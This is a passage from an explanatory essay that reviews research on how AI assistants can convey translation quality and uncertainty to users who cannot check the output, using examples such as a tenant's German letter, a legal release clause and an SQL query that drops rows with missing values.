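| Epilepsy diagnosis and medicines | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
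| Surgeons draining a knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Cause of a faint | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Not drinking or driving on a painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Painkillers to avoid | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The correct decision was to withhold the translation of the antibiotic instruction, but nearly half the physicians with labels would have given it to the patient. Both high-risk translations had the middle label, so these physicians had read that most of the meaning was there. The life-threatening translation had the worst label, and four in five withheld it. The physicians seem to have followed the labels fairly closely, even when the labels were wrong.

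#### How both results can be true

The overall score averages over good and bad translations, and the two aids helped with different ones. Physicians with labels did better on the adequate translations, and those with back-translations did better on the inadequate ones. An invented example with the same 15 adequate and 13 inadequate translations shows how this can produce the published pattern:

| | Labels | Back-translation |
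|---|---|---|
| Adequate translations given | 12 | 7 |
| Inadequate translations withheld | 6 | 10 |
| Correct decisions out of 28 | 18 | 17 |
| Confidence-weighted accuracy at confidence 3 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Inadequate translations given | 7 | 3 |

Labels do better than back-translation on both measures of accuracy, but they let through more than twice as many bad translations. If giving out a bad translation is ten times as harmful as withholding a good one, labels cause 7 × 10 + 3 = 73 units of harm and back-translation causes 3 × 10 + 8 = 38.

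Back-translation probably made the physicians suspicious of good translations because it added its own mistakes. It did better in the experiment by Ki and colleagues, where it roughly doubled confidence-weighted accuracy. But that experiment involved Spanish and used sentences on which bilingual annotators agreed, while the physicians worked with medical notes in Chinese.

Physicians in the label group also reported more confidence in using their system at work than those who saw back-translations (2.6 out of 5 compared with 1.6), even though back-translations exposed more of the dangerous errors. Seeing how badly a sentence had gone wrong may have lowered the back-translation group's confidence.

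The systems in this trial are several years old. Current models translate better and would probably recognise more of the nine harmful translations, so these percentages are not a reliable guide to how an assistant will do today. A current back-translator might also repair more errors when translating the text back. The two results could still conflict, because a label about overall quality can be reassuring even when the one wrong word is a dose.

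Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining quality scores with back-translation. For the tenant, the assistant could put a sentence with a poor score at the top of the list of things to check, with its back-translation beside it. It should still show the back-translation of her promise to pay if that sentence scores well, because two harmful translations in the trial had the best label.

### Marking words the user can read

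When Mehandru and colleagues asked the physicians what they would most like to see, they chose a simple indication of whether the translation was correct, an explanation of where the errors were, and error categories that matter in medicine.

WMT added a competition for the first of these in 2026. The task is to judge whether a passage is free of errors, defined as having a human rating of at least 85 and no marked errors (WMT task description, 2026). The description warns that this cut-off may not suit scores from other sources. The main intended use is commercial, such as deciding which translations a company can publish without human work. The tenant could use the same yes-or-no answer, but the usual notice that a chatbot can make mistakes doesn't provide it.

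An assistant could show where the errors are by colouring the suspect words in the German. If it marks "ab dem", the tenant learns that something may be wrong with two words she can't read. She can't tell whether the problem affects the date or the grammar, or whether it is a false alarm. This may be why highlights in the Spanish text helped least of the four aids Ki and colleagues compared. Highlights in the translation also can't show an omission, because there is nothing to colour. Zheng and colleagues found omissions or additions in 21.2% of their earlier model's translations of real-world texts. Their new model reduced that by 74%, which still leaves them in about one translation in 18.

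The assistant could mark the tenant's own request instead. If it underlines "by 15 October" in "I will transfer the full rent by 15 October", she can see that the doubt concerns her deadline. She knows how much the deadline matters and can say "no later than 15 October" if the original wording was unclear. If the German letter leaves out her sentence about the late fee, the assistant can underline that whole sentence in her request. The system by Kim and colleagues already records omissions on the original text, but they built it to score translations and did not test it on users.

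An addition doesn't match any words in her request. If the assistant has added "Ich bin mit der Miete im Verzug", it needs to include a line such as "The letter also says that you are in default with the rent. You did not write this." The assistant could also match a German error to the wrong English words, leading her to check something harmless. Scorers are still poor at finding exactly where an error starts and ends, according to Lavie and colleagues, so underlining a whole clause is safer than underlining one word.

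The mark should come with a reason, because a user who sees only an underlined phrase may reword it even if the translation was fine, as one participant did with the expired ID in the experiment by Zouhar and colleagues. Under "by 15 October", the assistant could write "The German may say *from* 15 October." The tenant can then ask for a correction without guessing what was wrong.

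## Wording uncertainty so that the user can act on it

Suppose the assistant has a doubt it can't settle by itself. The tenant asked it to say that she will transfer "the full rent" by 15 October, and it wrote "die volle Miete". German landlords distinguish the basic rent (Kaltmiete) from the rent including heating and other running costs (Warmmiete), so Mr Wagner could take the phrase to mean the larger sum when she means the smaller. The assistant estimates an 85% chance that he will understand her correctly. It could tell her that the sentence is "probably fine", that it is 85% sure, or that he might expect more money than she plans to send.

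### Words such as "likely"

People attach very different probabilities to the same word. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, one reader may take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50%, and another at least 75%. Each reader tends to interpret such words fairly consistently, although some researchers dispute this because context also affects the interpretation.

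*End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that people who use avalanche forecasts in Scotland took "likely" to mean anything from below 10% to 100%. Professional forecasters also disagreed about the word. Ten of the 19 took it to mean 50% or less, and the lowest estimate was 8%. Some of them may have felt that even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche is high. For the same reason, a tenant could read "likely" differently when it describes a promise to her landlord than when it describes the greeting.

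*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of health research, found that people took "rare" to mean 10% on average and "very likely" to mean 84%. But the assistant is writing for one person, whose interpretation may be far from these averages.

Some organisations officially define words such as "likely" as ranges of probability. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reports that "likely" means 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 66–100% at the UN's climate panel and 60–90% at NATO. EFSA's own *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that readers' interpretations matched the climate panel's definitions poorly, and that showing them the definitions helped only slightly. *Verbal probabilities* found that people's interpretations matched guidelines for American intelligence analysts almost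 perfectly for "roughly even chance" but less well for "likely" and "unlikely", which an assistant would need more often.

Such words are also too coarse for a letter with legal consequences. EFSA's "almost certain" starts at 99%, so a sentence with that label can have a one in 100 chance of being wrong. In the earlier example, a clause admitting default was worth flagging if its chance of being wrong was above one in 300.

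The assistant faces the same problem when it reads the reply. Earlier research described in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models convert words like "probably" to numbers much as people do, but that a model's prior beliefs about the statement distort its reading far more than a person's do. If Mr Wagner writes "Das geht wahrscheinlich" ("That will probably be all right"), the assistant should keep the "probably" so that the tenant can ask him for a firm answer.

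### Numbers and ranges

A number avoids disagreement about what words mean. Research on public statistics also gives developers some reassurance that admitting doubt will not drive users away. According to AI Impacts' *Paper Summary*, *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) found that when people saw the uncertainty in numbers, they became less confident in the figure itself but did not lose trust in its source.

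A range works well for a quantity. If a bank might take a day or two, "he should have the money between 15 and 17 October" is more useful to the tenant than a single date. A range around the assistant's confidence is less useful, because the tenant can do no more with "I am 80 to 90% sure" than with "I am 85% sure".

She also can't tell what the 85% refers to. It could mean that 85 in 100 such sentences contain no mistakes, or that 85 in 100 landlords would understand this one as she intends. If nobody has tested such figures, the 85% may not measure either of these.

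Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether it helps to show uncertainty in more detail. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on individual words. Everyone could open links or search the web.

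None of the three displays of uncertainty made people more accurate. The group that saw no uncertainty information was right 65.7% of the time, and the others were right between 61.7% and 64.8% of the time. Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. People who saw the diagram opened links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without a display. The confidence scores came from the model and were often too high. The researchers did not correct them because current systems have the same fault.

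Shading may have had this effect because people took the unshaded words as confirmed. If the assistant flags only "the full rent", the tenant may make the same mistake and assume that it has checked the rest of the letter. The assistant should therefore say what it did check, for example, "I compared the date with your request."

### "I'm not sure" or "it's unclear"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, compared two ways of hedging. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let all of them search the web. Three of the four groups also saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot had given in 2023, half of which were wrong. For one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". The third group saw the answers without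 hedges, and the fourth saw no AI answers.

| | No hedge | First person | Impersonal | No AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges made people significantly more accurate than no hedges, and impersonal hedges did not. But accuracy did not differ significantly between the two hedged groups, so the experiment supports hedging more strongly than it supports hedging in the first person. People were significantly more willing to use the system when its hedges were impersonal, so a company that watches its usage figures would be tempted to choose those.

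The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. The hedges helped by making people more careful. People in the first-person group reported doing their own web search for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. The most accurate group had no AI answers and searched for nearly everything.

The two wordings also led people to explain the uncertainty differently. Readers of impersonal hedges more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question (51.5% compared with 41.3%), and readers of first-person hedges more often blamed the system's limits (20.7% compared with 7.4%). An assistant can therefore choose wording that shows the user where the doubt comes from. The tenant can do little about "I am not sure this is the usual German term", because the doubt is about the assistant's knowledge. But if the assistant writes "Your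 request could mean the basic rent or the rent with heating", she can see that her own wording is ambiguous and clarify it in a few seconds.

Microsoft's design guidance, *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, draws on this experiment and suggests phrases such as "I am 60% confident that". It also warns that such measures can backfire and tells developers to test them with their own users.

Small changes in the wording of a hedge can affect how often people rely on an answer, at least at the extremes. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports an experiment in which people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time and "I am certain it's" 96% of the time. The figures were 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's". All four are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure"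 may be chance, but builders still can't assume that similar phrases are interchangeable.

### Longer answers are more convincing

A model may have useful information about how likely its answer is to be right without that information reaching the reader. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured this loss in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They had 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and estimate the chance that each answer was right, then compared these estimates with the models' internal probabilities.

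The study used a measure called AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied both the hedge ("I am not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and the length of the explanation. People adjusted their confidence to the hedge, as they should. Longer explanations also made them more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a hedge alone). A flag that includes a 100-word defence of "die volle Miete" might therefore make the tenant surer of the phrase without giving her any better reason to be.

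Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the hedge happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's confidence was more accurate, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation based on answers already collected, but it suggests that hedges that match the model's confidence would help readers judge an answer.

The uncertainty wording taught people when to doubt the model, but it did not help them give better answers, because they knew too little to improve on the model's. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

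The models are old, and newer ones may be better or worse at judging their own answers. But the problem will remain for readers who, like the tenant, have nothing else to rely on. A perfectly calibrated "I'm not sure" would help her recognise a doubtful German sentence but not repair it.

### Hedges in other languages

The assistant has to write its flags in the user's language, and a hedge may not keep its force in translation. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, both in that language and in English. Participants saw hard geography questions with only the start of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on the AI's answer or look it up themselves.

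People relied on answers more in Japanese than in English, whatever confidence or doubt the answers expressed, and they were also more likely to ignore a hedge. Hedges had about the same effect in German and French as in English. People relied on strongly worded answers 79% of the time in Japanese, 66% in English, 62% in German and 55% in French.

The researchers multiplied these rates by how often a model was wrong when it sounded certain. For GPT-4o, a model from 2024, that was 11.3% of strongly worded answers in English and 14.9% in Japanese. The chance that someone would rely on a wrong answer was therefore

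$$0.663 \times 0.113 \approx 7.5\%$$

in English and

$$0.789 \times 0.149 \approx 11.7\%$$

in Japanese. Current models probably make fewer such mistakes, but a better model doesn't change how Japanese speakers read a hedge.

If a builder writes one set of hedges in English and has a model translate them into 40 languages, the strength of the warnings could vary by language. Stating the specific problem is safer. A user who reads "Mr Wagner may expect the heating costs as well" learns to look into the heating costs, even if she discounts the "may".

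### A doubt she can act on

Most participants in these experiments could have looked up the answer, and much of the benefit of hedging came from prompting them to do so. The tenant can't look up whether Mr Wagner will misread her letter. If the assistant tells her only that it has doubts, she can either send the letter anyway or hold it and risk a late fee.

*U-Lens* (2026) describes the reader's task as finding where the uncertainty is, evaluating it and responding to it. For a user who can't read the output, the assistant has to do most of this work. A flag should name the part in doubt, explain what could go wrong and offer a next step that she can take without knowing German. Here are three ways to warn her about the same sentence:

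| Type of warning | Wording | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." | Nothing, because she can't check the German |
| Bare percentage | "This sentence is 85% likely to be correct." | Send or hold the letter, without knowing what is at stake |
| Specific flag | "The letter promises 'the full rent'. Mr Wagner may take this to include heating and other costs. If you tell me the amount in euros, I will add it." | Look at last month's bank transfer and type a number |

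If she types 640, the assistant can write "Ich überweise 640 Euro Miete bis zum 15. Oktober". This removes the doubt about the amount, and she can see for herself that the letter contains 640. Whenever possible, the next step should replace the doubtful words with something she can recognise in any language, such as an amount in figures. Otherwise, the assistant can ask her what she means or offer to leave the sentence out. She needs someone who reads German only if none of these works.

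The specific flag leaves out the 85%. She doesn't need it, because typing a number takes so little effort that it's worth doing whether the risk is 15% or 5%. A percentage becomes useful when the next step is expensive, such as paying a translator, and the builder has tested how reliable the percentage is.

### Whether more warnings protect more

Research on computer security suggests that extra warnings can do harm, so showing the disclaimer, the percentage and a flag on every sentence is not necessarily the cautious choice. According to *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), most quantitative studies have found that people dismiss security warnings more often than they should. Some researchers attribute this to *habituation*, where people respond less to a warning the more often they see it. Others found that people had misunderstood the warning.

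The best evidence for a fixed disclaimer comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), in which 400 people answered logic questions from an American law school test and estimated how many beans were in a jar, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. A reminder to verify the advice helped people decide when to follow it on the logic questions, but not on the jars. Highlighting uncertain words, or making people work out the AI's answer from hints, did not reliably help on either task. However, each participant saw the reminder only four times, in about ten minutes. Bo and colleagues doubt that the effect would survive long use, and the tenant may see the same disclaimer under every letter for years.

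More detailed warnings about AI in general can lower people's trust without making them more confident about deciding when to rely on it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested such warnings with 500 people who were considering chatbots for health information. Some saw only the usual disclaimer, and the others also read cards about specific risks, with examples. The cards lowered trust from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5, while confidence about deciding when to rely on a chatbot averaged 3.97 without the cards and 3.85 with them. The study did not test whether people's decisions got better, so the lower trust could be healthy caution or just avoidance. The paper also cites an analysis of 127 papers, which found that warnings that appeal to fear worked better when they included advice on how to respond.

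*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results for flags about the conversation itself. For two weeks, 45 frequent chatbot users had a browser tool that checked each answer for problems such as overconfidence or flattery and highlighted the passage concerned. Nearly all reported becoming more aware of the risks, but their behaviour did not necessarily change in any discernible way. The tool never prompted users to do anything before they carried on. The tenant's flag prompts her for an amount, which may make it harder to ignore, although the study did not test this kind of prompt.

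A disclaimer might even increase trust. In a survey of 52 people, *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) found that some took an AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty. This evidence is weak because the sample was small and participants may not have understood the question about how much the disclaimer influenced them. They rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5 when there was no disclaimer, compared with 3.26 when it was in a banner at the top.

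In an earlier example, trivial remarks made the tenant less likely to act on an important flag. A builder can use the same effect to decide how many flags to show. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a letter has five possible problems, with expected losses of €30, €8, €2, €1 and €0.40 if none are flagged. The assistant flags the largest first. The tenant has a 50% chance of acting on a single flag, and the chance of acting on each flag falls by five percentage points for every flag added.

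| Flags | Expected loss they cover | Chance she acts on each | Loss averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €30.00 | 50% | €15.00 |
| 2 | €38.00 | 45% | €17.10 |
| 3 | €40.00 | 40% | €16.00 |
| 4 | €41.00 | 35% | €14.35 |
| 5 | €41.40 | 30% | €12.42 |

Two flags protect her best, and five protect her less than one does. If her attention didn't fall, five flags would avert €20.70 and the cautious builder would be right. The best number of flags therefore depends on how quickly users of a particular assistant stop responding to them, which its builder can measure.

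### Telling the recipient

Mr Wagner can read German, so he might notice a problem that the tenant can't. The assistant could tell him about its doubt too, but it must keep that doubt separate from her message. If it isn't sure that "die volle Miete" is the right term and softens the sentence to "Ich überweise voraussichtlich die volle Miete" ("I expect to transfer the full rent"), he will think she isn't sure whether she can pay. Likewise, if she wrote that she will *probably* pay by 15 October, the assistant must not remove her hedge to make the letter sound more confident.

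A separate note, like the closing line about an AI translator suggested earlier, would avoid this confusion. But it would also reveal that she doesn't read German, and it could weaken her promise. In the research on public statistics, stating uncertainty made people less confident in the figure, and the figure in this letter is the rent she promises to pay. She needs Mr Wagner to believe it, and unlike a reader of official statistics, he has power over the person giving the figure.

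To see whether a note is worth including, suppose there is a 15% chance that he misunderstands the amount, and that this would cost her €100. If the note would prompt him to ask in 60% of those cases, it saves her 0.15 × 0.6 × €100, or €9, on average. If there is also a 10% chance that the note makes him refuse to waive a €50 charge, it costs her €5 on average, so it is only just worth including. Asking her for the amount first would avert nearly all of the €15 expected loss, and she would only have to type a number.

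The assistant should therefore settle the doubt with the user if it can, and suggest a note to the recipient only for what remains. The note should be as specific as a flag, so that Mr Wagner knows what to ask about. For example, she could write "I used a translation program. If the amount or the date is unclear, please ask me before you rely on it" rather than "This letter may contain translation errors". The assistant could also put her original text under the German, so that he can show it to someone who reads her language.

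For a letter about rent, that choice is still hers, but when a mistake could injure someone, preventing it matters more than sparing her some embarrassment about her German. If she is writing to a babysitter about her child's nut allergy and the assistant doubts its word for the nut, it should recommend telling the babysitter which word is in doubt and suggest adding a photograph of the nut.

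## Legal, medical and computer language the user cannot follow

An assistant can also write in the user's own language and still produce something she can't follow. Suppose the tenant has moved to a country where everyone speaks her language. A leak ruins her sofa, and her new landlord offers her €400. She tells the assistant, "Write that I accept the €400 for the sofa." It writes:

> In consideration of the payment of €400, I release the landlord from all present and future claims, whether known or unknown, arising out of or in connection with the tenancy.

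A tenant wanted to settle a dispute about a sofa. The sentence an AI assistant wrote for her could also make her give up her deposit and any claim for mould she finds next month. The assistant probably chose the wording because lawyers often use it to end disputes.

She knew she couldn't judge the German letter, but she can read nearly every word of this one and sees the right amount, so she may believe she has checked it. But she also has options she didn't have with the German letter, such as looking up "release", asking about a particular phrase, or showing the letter to any local lawyer. If the assistant has written code for her, she can run it and see what happens.

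### Reading without understanding

People who can read a text may still not understand it. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) tested 4,563 people, all of whom used English as their main language, on short texts about law, finance, medicine and other subjects they had not studied. Those who read the original texts answered only 44.3% of the five-option questions correctly, even when they could look back at the text. Those who read versions simplified by Google's Gemini got 48.2% right.

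The simplified versions also made people more confident, by 0.24 points on a scale from −2 to 2. The share of correct answers rose most for biomedical texts, by 14.6 percentage points. For legal texts it rose by 3.5 percentage points, although confidence also rose significantly. A plain version of a contract could therefore make the tenant surer of what it means while improving her understanding only slightly.

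People who can't program seem to know that AI-written code may be wrong, but many can't do much about it. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 people who have AI write code for them, split evenly among non-programmers, beginners and professionals. All three groups rated the quality of the code about the same and agreed that it can look right while hiding problems. About 45% of the professionals said they always check the code before using it. The only people who said they never check it were non-programmers. Non-programmers were also more likely to give up on fixing code because they couldn't understand it. People who also wrote code without AI checked more often. These are self-reports, but they suggest that another reminder that AI makes mistakes would achieve little.

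### Restating the finished text

A *plain restatement* describes in everyday words what a technical text does. It is the counterpart of a back-translation, and like one, it should come from a fresh request that leaves out what the user asked for. The difference matters a great deal for the settlement:

| Restatement made from | What the tenant reads |
|---|---|
| Her request | You accept €400 for the sofa. |
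| The finished sentence | You get €400. In return, you give up every claim against your landlord connected with this flat, including claims you don't know about yet. |

The first restatement is exactly what she wanted to hear, so she would sign.

Restating technical language in plain words can also expose invented facts. Suppose a health insurer refuses to pay for a knee operation and the patient asks for an appeal letter. The assistant writes that she "has failed conservative management". She may read this as criticism, but doctors mean that treatment without surgery, such as physiotherapy, did not help. If the assistant explains this and she has never had such treatment, she will see that the letter contains a false claim.

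For code, a restatement can be accurate and still hide the problem. Suppose Mr Wagner keeps a database of his 100 tenants and asks the assistant how many haven't paid this month. It writes a query in SQL, the usual language for databases:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM tenants WHERE status <> 'paid'
```

The status is "paid" for 70 tenants, "late" for 18 and missing for 12. The symbol `<>` means "is not equal to", but when SQL compares a missing value with "paid", the result is "unknown". The query counts only rows where the condition is true, so it leaves out those 12 tenants without warning and returns 18. If none of them has paid, the right answer is 30.

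"Counts the tenants whose status is not 'paid'" follows the code word for word and matches Mr Wagner's request. But in ordinary English, a blank status isn't "paid" either, so he would assume the query includes tenants with no status. The assistant needs to describe what the query does with his data: "Counts tenants with a status other than 'paid'. Leaves out 12 tenants who have no status."

### Do restatements of code help?

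Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *What It Wants Me To Say*, built an Excel add-in that used a language model to turn requests into Python code that users never saw. A separate program used fixed rules to translate the code into numbered steps. Because this program worked only from the code, it could not simply repeat the request. In one task, participants had to find how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won. The model sometimes counted the games played there instead. One participant noticed this immediately because the steps mentioned the "Host City" column, and told the system to use the "Winner" column.

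Twelve people used this version, and another twelve used one that gave general advice on writing requests. Everyone completed all three tasks, so the experiment can't show whether restatements prevent wrong answers. The group with restatements took about five minutes longer in total and needed more attempts on the third task (4.5 on average compared with 2.4), but neither difference was statistically significant. They more often recognised that an answer was partly right and went on to the next step (19 times compared with 7), and they said in interviews that the steps helped them find mistakes and trust the results. Only three of the 24 participants had little or no programming experience.

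Liu and colleagues also tested the restatements by feeding them back to the system as new requests. The results matched the original ones about 85% of the time. In the other cases, the restatement may have left something out, or the model may have interpreted it differently.

#### Steps that users can edit

There is stronger evidence for restatements that people can correct. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations*, describe a system called STEPS, which splits a database query into parts and explains each in plain English. If a step is wrong, the user rewrites it, and the system changes only that part of the query. Twenty-four people used STEPS and two earlier tools for ten minutes each, with eight tasks per tool:

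| Way of correcting the query | Tasks completed | Completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from the system | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Choosing from drop-down menus | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Editing the steps | 6.7 | 5.7 |

The ten participants who had never used SQL did about as well with STEPS as the other participants. Still, about one completed task in seven was wrong, even though people felt more confident with STEPS than with either of the other tools. The system reached 97.9% accuracy when Tian and colleagues simulated a user who noticed and corrected every wrong step, so the participants probably overlooked some wrong steps.

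*SQLucid* (2024) presents a later tool that links such steps to visual highlights. According to *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025), 30 people who tried it reached 85% accuracy, compared with 56% and 67% for the two older tools that Tian and colleagues used.

#### Steps that users can only approve

The results are much worse when people only have to accept or reject an answer. In *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations*, Rai, Weiland and colleagues (2024) showed 97 students with no programming background 30 questions with answers from a database. Thirteen of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the model's confidence score, another also saw which words in the question had influenced the model most, and a third saw both, plus the query in plain-English steps.

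| | Score only | Score and words | Score, words and steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 68.8% | 68.6% | 72.8% |
| Wrong answers caught | 49.5% | 48.6% | 45.3% |
| All decisions correct | 60.4% | 59.9% | 60.9% |

A student who accepted every answer would have scored 56.7%, so none of the explanations helped much. The students had practised on ten examples first and learned after every decision whether they were right. Those who saw the steps also spent significantly longer on the explanations.

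Differences between the two experiments may explain this. Tian's participants had to produce a correct result, so they had a reason to work through the steps, and they could fix any errors they found. The students, who took part for course credit, judged answers to someone else's questions. Tian and colleagues also compared whole tools, so STEPS may have done better partly because it made corrections easier, even if people understood the queries no better.

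An assistant should let the user change the restatement. If the tenant can replace "every claim connected with this flat" with "my claim for the sofa" and get a new letter, she has more reason to read the restatement closely than if she can only click "Approve".

#### Finding flaws in a correct explanation

Even careful people miss flaws they know enough to recognise. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked sales and marketing professionals to find flaws in data analyses that an AI model had done in code. Participants read only plain-language explanations, which the researchers had checked against the code. Every task included a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

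The first ten participants found many real flaws, but they caught none consistently, and all ten missed some that could lead to bad decisions. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000, and five of the ten noticed. In a second survey, eight of nine noticed when the explanation was divided into clear steps, but only four of nine did when each step also came with two alternative methods, perhaps because the alternatives were too technical. These groups are small, but the results give builders little reason to add more detail.

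People also noticed explicit mistakes more often than omissions. Most did not notice that an analysis of sudden peaks in sales had ignored holidays, which marketing professionals know well. Mr Wagner's query has the same kind of mistake, because it leaves out tenants. A restatement should therefore list what the text or code does not cover, because the user is unlikely to think of it.

### Legal and medical documents

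People already use AI for documents with serious consequences. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports on Stanford research into civil lawsuits filed in 2026 in California's San Francisco and Santa Clara counties. Excluding debt collection cases, more than a third showed signs of AI use.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) studied about 2.8 million civil cases in US federal courts. Plaintiffs without a lawyer brought 11.33% of them before generative AI became widespread and 16.94% afterwards. The rise was especially large in civil rights cases and cases under various other statutes. Of the complaints in those cases that didn't use a standard form, 13.9% looked AI-written after an adjustment for false alarms. Writing style can't prove who wrote a complaint, and AI may not explain the whole increase. The paper also distinguishes between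 a document's legal form and its legal effect. The tenant's release has the correct legal form but an effect she never intended.

Telling people not to use AI for legal questions is unlikely to work. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,252 people sent 3,847 legal queries to GPT-4, and argues that warnings may make such users more careful but won't stop them. *Objection Overruled!* (2024) found that lay people favoured a language model's legal advice over a lawyer's, although they could tell the two apart.

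A restatement can't reveal a fact that is missing from both the request and the document. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which lay people and lawyers wrote claims from the same facts. The lay people were worse at reporting legally important details, and retired judges who didn't know who had written the claims rated theirs lower. If the tenant forgets to mention that she reported the leak weeks before it ruined her sofa, the assistant will leave this out, and the restatement will still match her request. The assistant has to ask, "When did you first tell your landlord about the leak?"

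Evidence on medical texts is more encouraging, although it concerns research abstracts, not appeals to insurers. In *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025), biomedical experts found that the best models' plain-language versions rivalled human ones in accuracy and completeness, but not in simplicity or brevity. Automatic scores generally did not match the experts' judgments well, so a builder who tests restatements will need people to judge them. The models are clearly faster than people. According to earlier research cited in *ReLay* (2026), medical writers spend an average of more than 165 minutes on one plain-language summary, and few patients could pay for that.

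### What a plainer version leaves out

A restatement may be easy to read partly because it leaves out the difficult parts. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice such omissions. They told 306 English speakers that a system had translated texts from English into Chinese and back, but they had actually prepared the results in advance. ChatGPT had paraphrased the English to make it easy to read. For a second version, a researcher had restored content that ChatGPT had simplified or dropped. Each participant saw one kind of version beside the original and rated the version's quality from 1 to 7.

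The researchers measured how much of the original each version kept by dividing the number of content words the two texts shared by the number that appeared in either.

| | Words kept, readable version | Words kept, faithful version | Rating, readable version | Rating, faithful version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple stories | 0.377 | 0.713 | 5.27 | 5.85 |
| Difficult philosophy | 0.138 | 0.452 | 5.21 | 5.23 |

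People preferred the faithful version of the simple stories. For the philosophy, they rated the two versions almost the same, even though the readable one kept less than a third as many words as the faithful one. A tenant who sees the legal sentence beside its restatement may therefore still not notice what is missing, and probably won't when the sentence is hard.

A paraphrase can lose words without losing meaning, so the word counts probably exaggerate the loss. But two automatic measures that don't require identical words also scored the faithful versions higher. The experiment used only two texts of each kind, and the difficult ones, from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, differed from the stories in much more than difficulty. Mao and colleagues collected ratings of the two versions at different times. They also asked only about overall quality, so some people may have noticed the missing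 content and still liked the easier text.

Summaries can also drop the conditions that limit a claim. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original scientific texts. Most of the ten models drew broader conclusions than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Three of them, including ChatGPT-4o, did so in 26–73% of cases. Newer models have replaced these, but in this test the later models tended to do worse than the earlier ones.

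The conditions in a contract are often its most important part. Suppose a lease requires the landlord to return the deposit "provided that no sums are outstanding". "You will get your deposit back" is simpler, but it could badly mislead a tenant who owes €30 for heating.

Asking users which version they prefer won't reveal whether simplification has made the text less precise. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers favoured the AI's simplified version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgements, although replacing technical terms with general phrases could make the text less precise. The assistant can preserve some of that precision by keeping the term and explaining it: "You *release* the landlord, which means you give up the right to make these claims."

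The assistant can also check its restatement automatically. Guidroz and colleagues had a model split the original text into separate claims, look for each one in the simplified version, and list anything that had no source in the original. Their scoring gave 4 penalty points for an untrue addition and 2 for a missing claim. That may be reasonable for a biology article, but in the tenant's letter the missing claim could be that she gives up her deposit. For legal texts, a builder should set the penalty by how much the omission could harm the user.

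### Examples, test runs and consequences

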